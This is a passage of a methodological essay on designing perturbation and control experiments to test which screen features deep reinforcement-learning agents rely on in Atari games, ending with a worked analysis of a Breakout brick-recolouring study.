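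Other experiments also test an object's properties separately. Beylier and colleagues gave agents trained on their custom Pong games 100 trials in which they had to choose between two balls. Swapping the balls' colours did not change which ball the agents preferred. In River Raid, a game in which the player flies a jet along a river, Blüml and colleagues changed the colours, and a PPO agent's score fell from 16,186 to 368. The score of an agent that received only binary masks, which show where objects are but not their colours, fell only from 7,958 to 7,850. The prediction should therefore name a property, such as the colour of the bricks, and the alteration should change that property.

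### Strangeness and lost information

Even a well-aimed alteration can lower performance for reasons other than the agent's reliance on the altered feature. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) started a trained DQN agent in its usual position in Amidar, but with one stretch of passage already filled in. The agent's reward fell about tenfold, even though it was at least as close to finishing the level as before and nothing on the screen was hidden.

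Witty and colleagues divide game states into three groups. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy, and off-policy states are those another policy would reach. Unreachable states are valid under the rules, but no sequence of moves from the start leads to them. The player cannot fill a distant stretch without first walking to it, so the filled passage was unreachable and the agent had never trained on such a state.

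Removing information from an input also tends to make it off-distribution, and either change could cause a fall in score. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how misleading such a fall can be for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier labelled 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

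The strangeness of the altered images may not explain the whole gap between 0.5% and 63.53%, because the new classifiers could learn to use whatever pixels remained, including ones the original classifier had ignored. Accuracy after retraining measures how much useful information is left in the images, rather than how much the original classifier relied on the removed pixels.

Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried any signal, and removed the 12 uninformative inputs first. A linear model that they did not retrain got worse quickly, while retrained models did not get worse until informative inputs were removed. The researchers treat the first result as an error of the method without retraining. But all 16 inputs contain the same source of noise in different proportions, so a linear model can use the 12 to cancel noise in the other 4. The original model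 probably did rely on the 12, even though a new model could manage without them. The original model's drop in performance is the relevant one for predicting how a particular agent will fail.

### Three remedies and what they cost

Replacing the feature with something plausible makes the altered input less strange. Hooker and colleagues filled in missing pixels with the average colour, which is simple but produces unnatural pictures. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that several later studies found problems with using a fixed value, and describes a later variant called ROAD (Remove-and-Debias). *GANMEX* (2020) used a generative network to supply realistic replacements, which gave better explanations than blank ones in its tests, but the extra network can make errors of its own. Editing the game's state is often easier, because the game then draws a coherent frame. The agent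 may still be unable to handle a frame that looks plausible to a person, as with Witty and colleagues' filled passage.

Another remedy is retraining, as in Hooker and colleagues' ROAR ("remove and retrain"). A saliency method first ranks the pixels in every training and test image. The researchers replace the top-ranked pixels, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They then repeat the procedure with randomly chosen pixels. If the saliency method has found the informative pixels, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this one of the more defensible tests of a saliency method because it controls for the shift in distribution, but notes that the computation required has limited it to small-scale use.

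Retraining takes especially long for game agents. Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks at each level. Blüml and colleagues' PPO agents took 4 to 6 hours each to train, so the same design would need 25 agents and 100 to 150 hours of training for one ranking in one game, and about twice that with the random comparison. *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (2023) did adapt the idea to agents that learn by copying demonstrations, and judged the retrained agents by the rewards they earned.

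The more basic problem is that retraining removes the brittleness the experimenter wants to measure. An agent that has practised with recoloured bricks can't show how an unprepared agent would react to them. Retraining is more useful for checking whether the altered game can still be won. In HackAtari, PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 on that version and −12.6 when the opponent stopped following the ball. Agents trained on the altered version scored 18.1 on it, so it was still winnable. Witty and colleagues trained benchmark agents on their altered conditions for the same reason.

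If agents trained on the altered game do well, the game is playable, but if they fail, it may still be playable. Agents trained on Donkey Kong without its falling barrels scored 0, as did agents transferred from the ordinary game. People scored 50,000 on the same altered game, so it was playable and the agents had failed to learn it.

The remaining option is to alter the feature by increasing amounts and find the point where performance breaks down. Blüml and colleagues moved the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel and then by three. Their DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 after the one-pixel shift and to 475 after the three-pixel shift, while their PPO agent's score went from 1,406 to 1,533 and then to 1,158. Missing information can't easily explain a large loss after a one-pixel shift, since the shields are all still there and almost in their usual places.

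Each size of alteration requires another set of games, and a larger alteration can change the task itself. Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 angles, five degrees apart. Their PPO agent coped with most of them, including angles it may never have met in training, but scored nothing when the ball started horizontally. No player could have scored from that start, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side forever without reaching the bricks or the paddle.

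The sizes of alterations are also hard to compare across features, because no distance in pixels is naturally equivalent to a given change of colour. A control alteration of similar size can at least show how the agent reacts to unfamiliar input in general.

### Putting a number on the damage

The simple relative change that Beylier and colleagues used works in Breakout but not in games with negative scores. Blüml and colleagues' DQN agent averaged 19 in ordinary Pong and −15 when the opponent stopped following the ball:

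simple change = (−15 − 19) / 19 = −1.79

A loss of 179% has no clear meaning. The formula can also make an improvement look like a loss. Human players in the same study improved from an average of −15.19 in ordinary Pong to −12.2 in the altered version, but dividing the change by the negative original score gives −0.20.

Blüml and colleagues avoid this by measuring every score from the level that an agent choosing random actions would reach:

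corrected change = [(altered − random on altered) − (original − random on original)] / |original − random on original|

A random agent scored −20.62 on both versions of Pong. The DQN agent was therefore 39.62 points better than random in the ordinary game and 5.62 points better in the altered one:

corrected change = (5.62 − 39.62) / 39.62 = −0.86

The agent lost 86% of its advantage over random play. For the human players, the corrected change is +0.55, which has the right sign.

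Each version of the game needs its own random-play baseline, because an alteration can make points easier to get. In one variant of Asterix, random play scored about nine times as many points as in the original, so the DQN agent's raw score understated the damage.

| Player and game | Original (random) | Altered (random) | Simple change | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 19 (−20.62) | −15 (−20.62) | −1.79 | −0.86 |
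| People, Pong | −15.19 (−20.62) | −12.2 (−20.62) | −0.20 | +0.55 |
| DQN, Asterix | 10,212 (218.75) | 3,812 (2,062.5) | −0.63 | −0.82 |

The corrected figure can still fall below −1 if the altered agent does worse than random. It also becomes unstable when the original agent was barely better than random, because the denominator is then close to zero. Bowling is an extreme case, for which Blüml and colleagues list a random score of 63.12 in the ordinary game, next to 23.1 from earlier work. Their PPO agent scored 67, so it beat random play by either about 4 points or about 44. Any loss looks about eleven times larger with the first figure than with the second. In Breakout, a random agent scores only about 1 point, so the correction hardly matters for an agent that scores 400.

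### Floors and the number of games

When an alteration reduces every agent's score to the minimum, no formula can show which agent was damaged more. Blüml and colleagues altered Bank Heist so that two police cars constantly chased the player. All five types of deep agent they tested scored 0, although their original scores ranged from 388 to 1,319. Every agent's corrected change is therefore about −1, however much it relied on the police cars' usual behaviour. In a comparison of two agents, these equal changes would look like evidence that reliance makes no difference. A milder alteration that leaves at least some agents above 0 would be more informative.

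Witty and colleagues offer another measure for value-based agents, the return the network predicts from a state minus the return the agent then earns. The total reward from an altered state depends partly on how much reward is available from there, and the prediction error is less sensitive to this. If no reward is available and the network predicts none, the error is correctly zero.

Scores also vary from episode to episode, so the number of episodes matters. Beylier and colleagues averaged scores over 10 episodes per agent in each condition, with 10 agents per algorithm. Blüml and colleagues used 30 episodes spread over three random seeds. They also made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time and began each episode with a random number of idle steps. Without some such randomness, episodes of a deterministic game could be nearly identical.

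Thirty episodes are enough to detect a collapse in score but not a small change. When the Space Invaders shields moved by one pixel, the PPO agent's score rose from 1,406 (95% confidence interval 1,179 to 1,668) to 1,533 (1,320 to 1,725). The intervals overlap so much that the improvement may be due to chance.

A few exceptional games can also distort an average. Blüml and colleagues therefore report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. If eight games give 0, 10, 12, 12, 14, 16, 20 and 400 points, the ordinary mean is 60.5 and the interquartile mean is 13.5. The interquartile mean better describes a typical game. But if an alteration makes an agent fail completely in one game out of five, this method discards all of those failures with the lowest quarter of the scores. An experimenter who cares about occasional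 failures should also report the full spread of scores.

More episodes can't make up for too few agents. Tosch and colleagues tested ten Breakout agents that were trained with an algorithm called ACKTR and differed only in their random seeds. One of them averaged below 2 points in every trial. Playing a thousand games with that agent would have measured its score precisely, but the result would have been badly misleading about how well ACKTR performs.

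## Designing control perturbations on features the agent does not use

The control perturbation is meant to rule out the possibility that the agent fails at any visible change to the screen. A faint change in one corner would be a weak control, because it would leave almost any agent's score intact.

### Negative controls and double dissociation

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they try to separate a drug's effects from differences between the people who take it and those who don't. In *Negative Controls*, Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) proposed adopting a check that laboratory scientists often use, which is to repeat a procedure without its key ingredient and expect no effect. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* gives an example. Older people who had a flu vaccine went to hospital less often during the flu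 season, which could mean that the vaccine worked or that healthier people had chosen to get it. Researchers looked at the months before the flu season, when the vaccine had no flu to prevent. The gap between vaccinated and unvaccinated people was virtually the same then, so the vaccine probably wasn't the main reason for the gap during the flu season.

According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) in *Negative controls and how to use them*, a valid negative control must have no causal effect on the outcome and must be open to the same biases as the thing under study. In Breakout, the control alteration must therefore leave alone everything the agent uses but be just as unfamiliar to it as the recoloured bricks. The faint change in the corner meets only the first condition. A later paper, *Negative controls*, points out that a control can also look clean by accident, because two biases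 can cancel out and give a result near zero. For example, an alteration might confuse the agent slightly while making the ball easier to pick out.

Neuropsychologists use a stricter design, called double dissociation, to show that two abilities depend on different brain processes. One patient who speaks haltingly but understands speech well is not enough, because speaking may be the harder task and so the first to suffer from any damage. A second patient who speaks fluently but understands little makes the evidence much stronger, because if speaking were just harder, nobody should lose comprehension and keep fluent speech.

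The comparison of QR-DQN and PPO on bricks and a control is not a double dissociation. Suppose that each agent has a general fragility f, that each alteration has a strength s, and that the loss is simply f × s, whatever the agents rely on. With invented values:

| | Bricks recoloured (s = 1) | Control altered (s = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| **QR-DQN** (f = 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| **PPO** (f = 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.005 |

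This is the predicted pattern, with one large loss and three small ones, but reliance on bricks plays no part in producing it. A double dissociation would rule the model out, because if QR-DQN were simply the more fragile agent, it would lose more under every alteration. The experimenter would need another feature that PPO uses and QR-DQN doesn't, and altering it would have to hurt PPO more. Such a feature may not exist in Breakout, where both agents need the ball and the paddle. Without one, the experimenter has to show in some other way that the control alteration wasn't just too weak to matter.

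### Positive controls

OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a guide from a network of health-data researchers, describes controls as research questions whose answers are already known. The answer is "no effect" for a negative control and "some effect" for a positive control. The most useful positive control here is an agent known to use the control feature. If scrambling the score display ruins the performance of an agent that depends on the display, the scrambling is strong enough to do damage. The QR-DQN agent's steady score under the same scrambling is then evidence that it does not depend on the display.

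Another positive control applies the same type of alteration to a feature that every agent needs. Blüml and colleagues turned the paddle and the ball in Breakout red and tested six types of agent that play from pixels. Five lost at least 94% of their scores, with PPO falling from 391 to 4. The sixth, IMPALA, has a more complex network and fell from 303 to 76. The altered game was no harder in itself, since human scores rose from about 8 to about 10. An agent that received only binary masks, without colours, scored 259 before the change and 256 after.

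Recolouring can therefore destroy these agents' play, even when it affects only a few pixels. Recolouring the score display may still be a weak alteration, because the display differs in position, size and brightness from what was recoloured in these tests. Measuring its strength requires an agent that uses the display.

### Choosing the control feature

Once a suitable positive control is available, designing the negative control takes five steps:

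1. Choose a feature that has no apparent use in the task.
2. Confirm that the agents in the experiment make little use of it.
3. Match the control alteration to the target alteration.
4. Predict "no effect" in advance, and define how small a change counts as none.
5. Test whether the change really is that small, instead of reporting that it was not statistically significant.

Agents can learn to use the score display in Atari games even though it has no effect on play, so altering it is not necessarily a valid control. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar case in agents trained on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where moving right earned reward. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner. Agents then trained on the scoreboard alone still reached the training target of 5,000 reward.

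When Song and colleagues instead blacked out the scoreboard throughout training, agents did better on 11 unseen levels. Average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, while the standard deviation between runs was 40. They call the problem observational overfitting, meaning that the agent learns to use parts of the observation that correlate with progress in the training levels but don't affect how the game works. Clouds and background textures also lit up in the maps, probably because the background slides backwards as the character runs forwards.

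A good score in training can't rule this out, as Song and colleagues show with a linear model. In a version with just one number, let s be the character's true position and ks the best action. The screen displays the position twice, as the character's location u and as a counter v. In training, u = v = s, so the agent can mix the two in any proportion α:

a = αku + (1 − α)kv = ks

An agent with α = 1 ignores the counter, and one with α = 0 uses nothing else, but the two play identically until the experimenter shifts the counter by d. The action then changes by (1 − α)kd, which is zero for the first agent and kd for the second. Training alone may not remove this dependence. For a one-step version of their full model, the researchers show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot eliminate the part of the policy that uses the unreliable copy.

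Atari agents can use the score display too, like the Amidar agent that often died early when its displayed score changed erratically. An experimenter should therefore check whether each agent uses the display, as with any other feature. Any agents that do can serve as the positive control.

### Expert judgement or the measure itself

To find a feature the agent does not use, an experimenter can ask someone who knows the game or pick one with a low score on the measure of reliance. Puri and colleagues tried both in chess to test whether their saliency method, SARFA, was robust to irrelevant changes. They collected 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move, and had three strong players (rated above 2200) mark the pieces that mattered for that move. A piece counted as important if most of them marked it.

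In one version of the test, the researchers removed one piece from each position, chosen at random from those the players had labeled unimportant. In the other, they chose from the pieces that were unimportant according to SARFA. They then made new saliency maps and compared them with the players' labels using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen important piece gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. A perfect map scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.92 in both versions, the same as for the original positions.

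This result concerns only the maps. Puri and colleagues did not report whether the engine, Stockfish, still found the right move. The equal figures also do not show that the two ways of choosing a control are interchangeable. An AUC of 0.92 means that SARFA's choices largely matched the players', so a random draw would often have landed on a piece that was unimportant on both lists. The pieces on which the lists differed would be more informative, but the experiment did not test them separately.

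Expert players know which pieces matter to the solution, but the engine may use others. A saliency measure is computed from the engine's own outputs, but if it wrongly gives a piece a low score, that piece is a bad control. Using SARFA to choose controls is also nearly circular, because SARFA scores a piece by removing it, so removing a low-scoring piece mostly repeats the measurement.

SARFA could select a bad control, such as the white queen, which has low saliency in the position with the bishop move. Removing the queen may well leave the agent's choice of move unchanged and still lose the game. When the prediction is about the agent's score, the control feature has to be unimportant to that score, and a measure based on the choice of action can't guarantee this.

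Requiring several kinds of evidence is safer. Bots and colleagues describe a screening procedure that does this for drug safety. A drug qualifies as a negative control for a side effect only if, among other things, its label does not list the effect, trials and large observational studies have found no association, and there are no highly suggestive case reports. A comparable standard for a game agent might be that the feature has no role in the rules and that two different measures, such as LRP and blurring, both show little reliance on it. The experimenter could also choose the control using one set of trained agents and run the test on another, to avoid trying several controls and keeping the one that happened to have no effect.

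### Matching the alterations

Altering a feature the agent ignores is still a weak control if the alteration is much milder than the target alteration. Beylier and colleagues matched their controls by pixel count, which is a sensible start, but the red paddle and ball show that the number of altered pixels does not reliably predict how badly the agent fails.

A control perturbation close to the target feature is better than one in a far corner. The network's early layers apply the same filters everywhere on the screen, but the next layer has separate weights for each location, so an agent might be sensitive to unfamiliar input in the middle of the screen and nearly unaffected by it at the edges.

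The control object should match the altered feature in how it moves, because the agent receives four frames at once. Recolouring a stationary object alters the same pixels in all four frames, while recolouring a moving object alters a short trail of positions. If the bricks are recoloured, the control should therefore be another stationary object, with a change that stays the same from frame to frame. Replacing the score display with random digits would add flicker that the recoloured bricks don't have.

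Brightness is easy to get wrong, because the usual Atari preprocessing discards colour. The standard conversion from red, green and blue values to grey is:

grey = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

On a grayscale from 0 to 255, pure green becomes 150, pure red 76 and pure blue 29. Suppose the experimenter turns 1,000 pixels of red brick (the target) and 1,000 pixels of green scenery (the control) blue. The two changes look similar to a person, but the bricks darken by 47 levels and the scenery by 121, so the control is about two and a half times as strong as the target. Making the control too weak is a worse mistake, because it makes the agent look robust.

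The same formula provides a check on the experiment. Recolouring the bricks in a different hue with the same grey level changes what a person sees but not the network's input, apart from rounding. If the score still falls, something is wrong with the experiment. Researchers in political science and economics often call this kind of check a placebo test. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes it as looking for an association that should be absent if the design's assumptions hold.

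The feature's role in the task is the hardest property to match. Bricks affect where the ball goes and a score display doesn't, so altering the display might be harmless because the agent has no reason to respond to anything in that area. A control with a more similar role would be more convincing, but the agent would also be more likely to use it.

### Two balls in Pong

Beylier and colleagues' two-ball Pong game comes close to an ideal match. The balls move at the same speed and look alike except that one is white and the other yellow. In the Distractor version, only the white ball affects the reward. In the Dual version, the agent also gains a point for hitting the yellow ball and loses one for missing it. Both balls start from the middle and move toward the same side, but one goes up and the other down, so the agent has to choose which to meet first.

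In the 100 choice trials, an agent could reach either ball but not both. The 20 agents tested from each version most often went for the ball with the larger attention share, which was the white one for the Distractor agents and the yellow one for the Dual agents. These opposite preferences resemble a double dissociation, but the trials measured choices rather than losses. An experimenter could complete the dissociation by altering one ball at a time. If the Distractor agents lost more when the white ball changed and the Dual agents lost more when the yellow one did, general fragility could not explain both results.

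The yellow ball is not a suitable control for the Distractor agents because they did not ignore it. It kept a noticeable share of their attention even though it gave them no reward, and they sometimes went for it in the trials. The similarity that makes it a good match may also make it hard for the agents to ignore.

The colour swap that reportedly left these preferences unchanged was a different experiment, in which Beylier and colleagues trained 20 new agents per version with the colours exchanged from the start. Their appendix reports the agents' attention shares instead of their choices, and the shares again followed each ball's role in the game. This is good evidence that the colours did not determine which ball the agents learned to rely on, but it doesn't show how an agent trained with one set of colours would react to the other.

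Even a swap after training would have been a mild test. The white ball's colour is (236, 236, 236) and the yellow ball's is (255, 255, 0). Using the standard weights:

white: 0.299 × 236 + 0.587 × 236 + 0.114 × 236 = 236

yellow: 0.299 × 255 + 0.587 × 255 + 0.114 × 0 ≈ 226

The network receives the two balls as nearly identical shades of light grey, only about 10 of the 255 levels apart, although a person sees two clearly different colours. The agents may not tell the balls apart by shade. The computer-controlled opponent always follows the white ball, so its paddle shows which ball is which, and in the Dual version the yellow ball passes through that paddle. A stronger test would keep the trained agents, make one ball much darker than the other, and then swap the shades.

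### Predicting and testing "no effect"

Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result, and to state which biases they expect and in which direction. Unfamiliar input should normally lower a game agent's score, but a substantial increase after the control alteration also contradicts the prediction of "no effect".

A non-significant difference is not enough to confirm the prediction. For example, if ten agents have an average relative change of −0.04 under the control, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to +0.07. The change is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a loss of nearly 15%. A less careful experiment with fewer agents would have a wider interval and be even more likely to produce a non-significant result.

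Equivalence testing requires evidence for a claim of no effect. The experimenter first sets a margin, say 0.10 in either direction, within which a change is too small to matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out a loss of 0.10 or more, and another does the same for a gain. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For the ten agents, that interval runs from about −0.13 to +0.05, so the data do not rule out a loss of 0.10 or more. With 40 agents and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.00, and both tests would succeed.

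The right margin depends on the size of the predicted loss. A margin of 0.10 is reasonable if recolouring the bricks is predicted to lower the agent's score by 90%, but not if the predicted drop is 15%. The PPO agents need the same test when the bricks change colour, because the predicted effect on them is also little or nothing.

A single control can fail for reasons specific to it, so it helps to have several. Bots and colleagues describe a method that uses many negative controls to estimate how large an effect tends to appear where none exists. Its original applications used 37 and 67 controls. An experimenter could similarly alter 19 unused features, one at a time, and compare the resulting losses with the loss from altering the bricks. If the brick change were another arbitrary alteration, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest of the 20 losses. That calculation assumes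 that the alterations are comparable, so matching still matters. The controls would also take work to build, because HackAtari's more than 224 variations are spread over more than 33 games, or about seven per game, and many of them change things that agents need.

### People as a control for difficulty

A control alteration can't show whether the target alteration made the game harder. Blüml and colleagues tested this with human players. For each of their 15 games, they chose a change that hurt most of the agents but that they expected people to handle at least as well as the original. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15. Players were paid £7, plus up to £3 for good scores. The researchers analysed results from 128 people.

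Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, removing the enemies raised the average from 2,626 to 12,192, while a PPO agent's score fell from 1,836 to 0. The two exceptions were Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man:

| Game and change | People, original | People, changed | Change relative to random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist, constant police chase | 269 | 242 | −0.05 |
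| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 | 674 | −0.37 |

In Bank Heist, the change also made successful robberies more valuable, so players who could evade the police might gain and others might lose. The drop in the average is tiny compared with the differences between players. The drop in Ms. Pac-Man is larger. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players may have been tired, since most had already got slightly worse between practice and the first scored session, or that they had learned safe routes that did not work in the new maze. If the second explanation is right, the humans failed in much the same way as the agents. Still, the five types of deep agent tested on this change lost between 67% and 98% of their advantage over random play, so extra difficulty is unlikely to explain all of the loss.

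Everyone played the changed version last, so its scores also reflect extra practice, which may explain some of the improvement in other games. A second group that played the original game in both scored sessions would have shown how much people improve or tire without any alteration.

The players were also beginners, averaging about 8 points in ordinary Breakout, compared with 391 for the PPO agent. An alteration could leave the basic game just as easy but spoil a technique that only strong players use, such as sending the ball through a tunnel to bounce around behind the bricks. That would hardly affect beginners' scores. Expert players would be a better control for an agent this strong, as would agents trained from the start on the altered game.

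## A worked example: recolouring the bricks in Breakout

The Breakout experiment by Beylier and colleagues covers all four cells of the test, comparing agents that rely heavily on the bricks with agents that rely on them much less, under both a target and a control alteration. The result fits the prediction almost perfectly, but the 40 agents provide far fewer than 40 independent comparisons.

### The experiment and its result

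Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO. After every million steps of training, each agent played ten games of ordinary Breakout, ten with the bricks recoloured, and ten with the score display and the wall above the bricks recoloured. Each algorithm's average at a checkpoint therefore comes from 100 games per version.

The researchers also tracked the agents' attention shares during training. Early on, the bricks and the score display lost share to the ball and the paddle in much the same way under all four algorithms, before scores rose noticeably. The bricks then regained share in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, reaching about 60%, but stayed at about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. Beylier and colleagues partly attribute this difference to the replay buffer, whose size they varied in a separate experiment.

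| Algorithm | Ordinary score | Share on bricks | Relative change, bricks recoloured | Relative change, score display and wall recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 200 | about 60% | approaches −1 | about 0 |
| QR-DQN | about 400 | about 60% | approaches −1 | about 0 |
| A2C | about 400 | about 20% | about 0 | about 0 |
| PPO | about 400 | about 20% | about 0 | about 0 |

The change under the target alteration minus the change under the control is about −1 for QR-DQN and about 0 for PPO. The extra loss associated with using the bricks is therefore close to 1, which is about the maximum possible because Breakout scores cannot go below zero.

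The early checkpoints deserve little weight, because a fall from 2 points to 1 gives −0.5, the same as a fall from 400 to 200.

### What kind of failure this was

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) notes that a player can clear the bricks in Breakout only twice, which limits the score to 864, so one full set is worth 432 points. An average score of 400 is nearly a full set, and DQN's 200 is less than half. If a QR-DQN agent's relative change from 400 is −0.95, it scores about 20 points and leaves most of the bricks standing.

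That is a surprisingly large loss if the agents were using the bricks to plan their shots. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes how strong agents tunnel through the wall by repeatedly sending the ball at the same spot. In one recording, the saliency map for the agent's value estimate moves to the far left of the bricks and stays there for about 70 frames. An agent that could no longer tell where to tunnel would lose this advantage, but it could still return the ball and clear bricks wherever the ball landed. An agent that scores only 20 points must be missing the ball, or perhaps failing to launch it.

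The new shade therefore probably also interferes with how the network handles the ball and paddle. The last hidden layer combines signals from the whole screen, so an unusual signal from a large block of bricks could overwhelm the signal from a small ball. If so, the agents need the bricks to look normal, which is different from using them to decide where to aim, and an attention share of 60% is compatible with either.

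The collapse does address one doubt about the shares, that the bricks might raise or lower a value-based network's estimates for all actions equally. If the recolouring had only shifted every estimate by the same amount, the agents would have played as before.

The paper's methods and results describe the alteration as a change of colour, but the caption of its overview figure calls it "brick occlusion". Painting the bricks the background colour would hide them, so the agents would lose information as well as face an unfamiliar screen. The rest of this discussion assumes that the bricks stayed visible.

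### How far to trust the attention shares

Beylier and colleagues also found the value-based agents' preference for the bricks with the three other saliency methods, using five agents per algorithm. For the PPO and A2C agents, the results varied by method, and SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share of the saliency than the other methods did.

The recolouring result can't settle that disagreement, because using it that way assumes that reliance predicts damage, which is what the experiment is supposed to test. Without that assumption, PPO agents could rely heavily on the bricks, as SmoothGrad indicates, and still not suffer when the bricks change. The replications cover only the shares, so they make it more likely that the value-based agents do rely more on the bricks, but they add no evidence about what happens when the bricks change.

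The test images are another possible source of error. All 50 came from A2C agents, roughly half of them from untrained agents that had probably hit few bricks. A nearly complete set of bricks covers more pixels, which tends to raise the bricks' share. This matters less here because the collapse also seems to happen while most of the bricks are still in place.

The A2C images are unlikely to explain the final gap between 60% and 20%. They could also have been less familiar to the DQN and QR-DQN agents than to the A2C agents. But when Beylier and colleagues generated new images at each measurement, the DQN and QR-DQN agents still depended heavily on the bricks at the end of training.

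### Four algorithms are only four cases

Suppose that an algorithm's reliance on the bricks has nothing to do with how its agents react to recoloured ones, and that two of the four algorithms happen to produce brittle agents. The brittle pair could be any of six:

- DQN and QR-DQN
- DQN and A2C
- DQN and PPO
- QR-DQN and A2C
- QR-DQN and PPO
- A2C and PPO

Only DQN and QR-DQN would match the prediction. Chance alone would therefore produce the observed pattern one time in six, or about 17%. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

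Training ten agents per algorithm does not improve these odds. It shows very clearly that QR-DQN agents collapse and PPO agents do not, but it doesn't show why. The ten QR-DQN agents share a learning rule and settings, any of which could make an agent brittle regardless of how much it relies on the bricks. Testing more algorithms would help much more than training more agents. With six algorithms, three of them heavily reliant on the bricks, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 20.

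The one-in-six figure understates the probability of getting the predicted result by chance, because it treats the four algorithms as unrelated. QR-DQN is a modification of DQN, and both are value-based algorithms that learn from a buffer of 100,000 past steps. A2C and PPO are both policy-gradient algorithms, and Beylier and colleagues trained them on 100 copies of the game at once. If related algorithms always succeed or fail together, either DQN and QR-DQN collapse or A2C and PPO do, and the predicted result would occur by chance half the time.

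DQN's low score complicates the result further, because its agents' collapse might be related to their weaker play. Leaving DQN out avoids this problem but leaves only three algorithms, one of which collapsed. If one of the three had collapsed at random, it would have been the brick-reliant one a third of the time. But QR-DQN agents collapsed despite scoring about 400, so weak play is not necessary for the collapse. The comparison of QR-DQN with PPO and A2C is the best evidence in the experiment.

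### What individual agents could add

Individual agents could provide some of the missing comparisons. If reliance predicts damage, the QR-DQN agents with larger brick shares, among the ten trained, should lose more when the bricks change. Beylier and colleagues do not report whether attention correlates with damage across individual agents, either within an algorithm or across all 40.

A correlation across all 40 would not be very informative anyway, because two separate clusters are enough to produce a strong one. Six invented agents illustrate the problem:

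| Agent | Share on bricks | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based A | 58% | −0.94 |
| Value-based B | 60% | −0.97 |
| Value-based C | 62% | −0.94 |
| Policy-gradient A | 18% | −0.01 |
| Policy-gradient B | 20% | +0.02 |
| Policy-gradient C | 22% | −0.01 |

The correlation across all six is −0.996, but within each group of three it is exactly zero. The overall correlation is strong only because the two groups differ in both reliance and damage, so it is much weaker evidence that greater reliance means greater damage than its size suggests.

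It is therefore better to look within an algorithm, but there may not be enough variation there. Beylier and colleagues tested how distinct the algorithms' attention profiles were, where a profile is an agent's list of shares for the ball, paddle, bricks and score display. Their method, called ANOSIM, ranks every pair of agents from most to least similar and then compares pairs from different algorithms with pairs from the same algorithm:

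R = (mean rank of different-algorithm pairs − mean rank of same-algorithm pairs) / (N(N − 1)/4)

With N = 40 agents, there are 780 pairs and the denominator is 390. R is 0 if the algorithm makes no difference and 1 if every pair from the same algorithm is more alike than any pair from different algorithms. In Breakout, R was 0.90, with a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 random reshufflings.

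This is strong evidence that each algorithm produces a characteristic profile. But it also means that agents trained with the same algorithm had similar profiles, so the small differences among ten QR-DQN agents could be mostly measurement noise. Their score losses may not vary much either, since they all score close to the minimum. A milder change of shade that roughly halved the average QR-DQN agent's score would leave more room for differences between agents.

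Another option is to compare the same agents at different points in training. In QR-DQN agents, the bricks' share falls early and later recovers, so recolouring should do more damage as it recovers. The paper plots attention and damage throughout training but does not test whether they rise together. Even if they did, the agents would also be changing in other ways, such as getting better at the game.

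### Whether the control was strong enough

Beylier and colleagues matched the control to the bricks by pixel count, but they do not mention matching the change in brightness, so the bricks' shade of grey could have changed much more than the control's. If it did, the QR-DQN agents' steady scores under the control would be weaker evidence that the agents can cope with unfamiliar screens in general.

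A difference in brightness between the bricks and the control cannot explain why only the QR-DQN agents collapsed, because the PPO agents faced the same recoloured bricks. QR-DQN agents could still be more fragile in general, with the control too mild to reveal it.

The choice of control feature is also open to doubt, because the researchers measured shares for the ball, paddle, bricks and score display but not for the wall. They describe the wall's colour as something the agents do not attend to, which may well be true. But a tunnelling agent scores by bouncing the ball between the top of the bricks and the ceiling, so the wall has some role in the game. If any of the agents rely on its appearance, their steady scores would be evidence against the prediction.

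Beylier and colleagues write in the text that the control had "no measurable effect", but in a figure caption that it had little effect. They did not set a margin for what counts as no effect or run an equivalence test. This hardly matters with a target loss near 100%, because even a 10% loss under the control would leave most of the difference.

### Red bricks and six other agents

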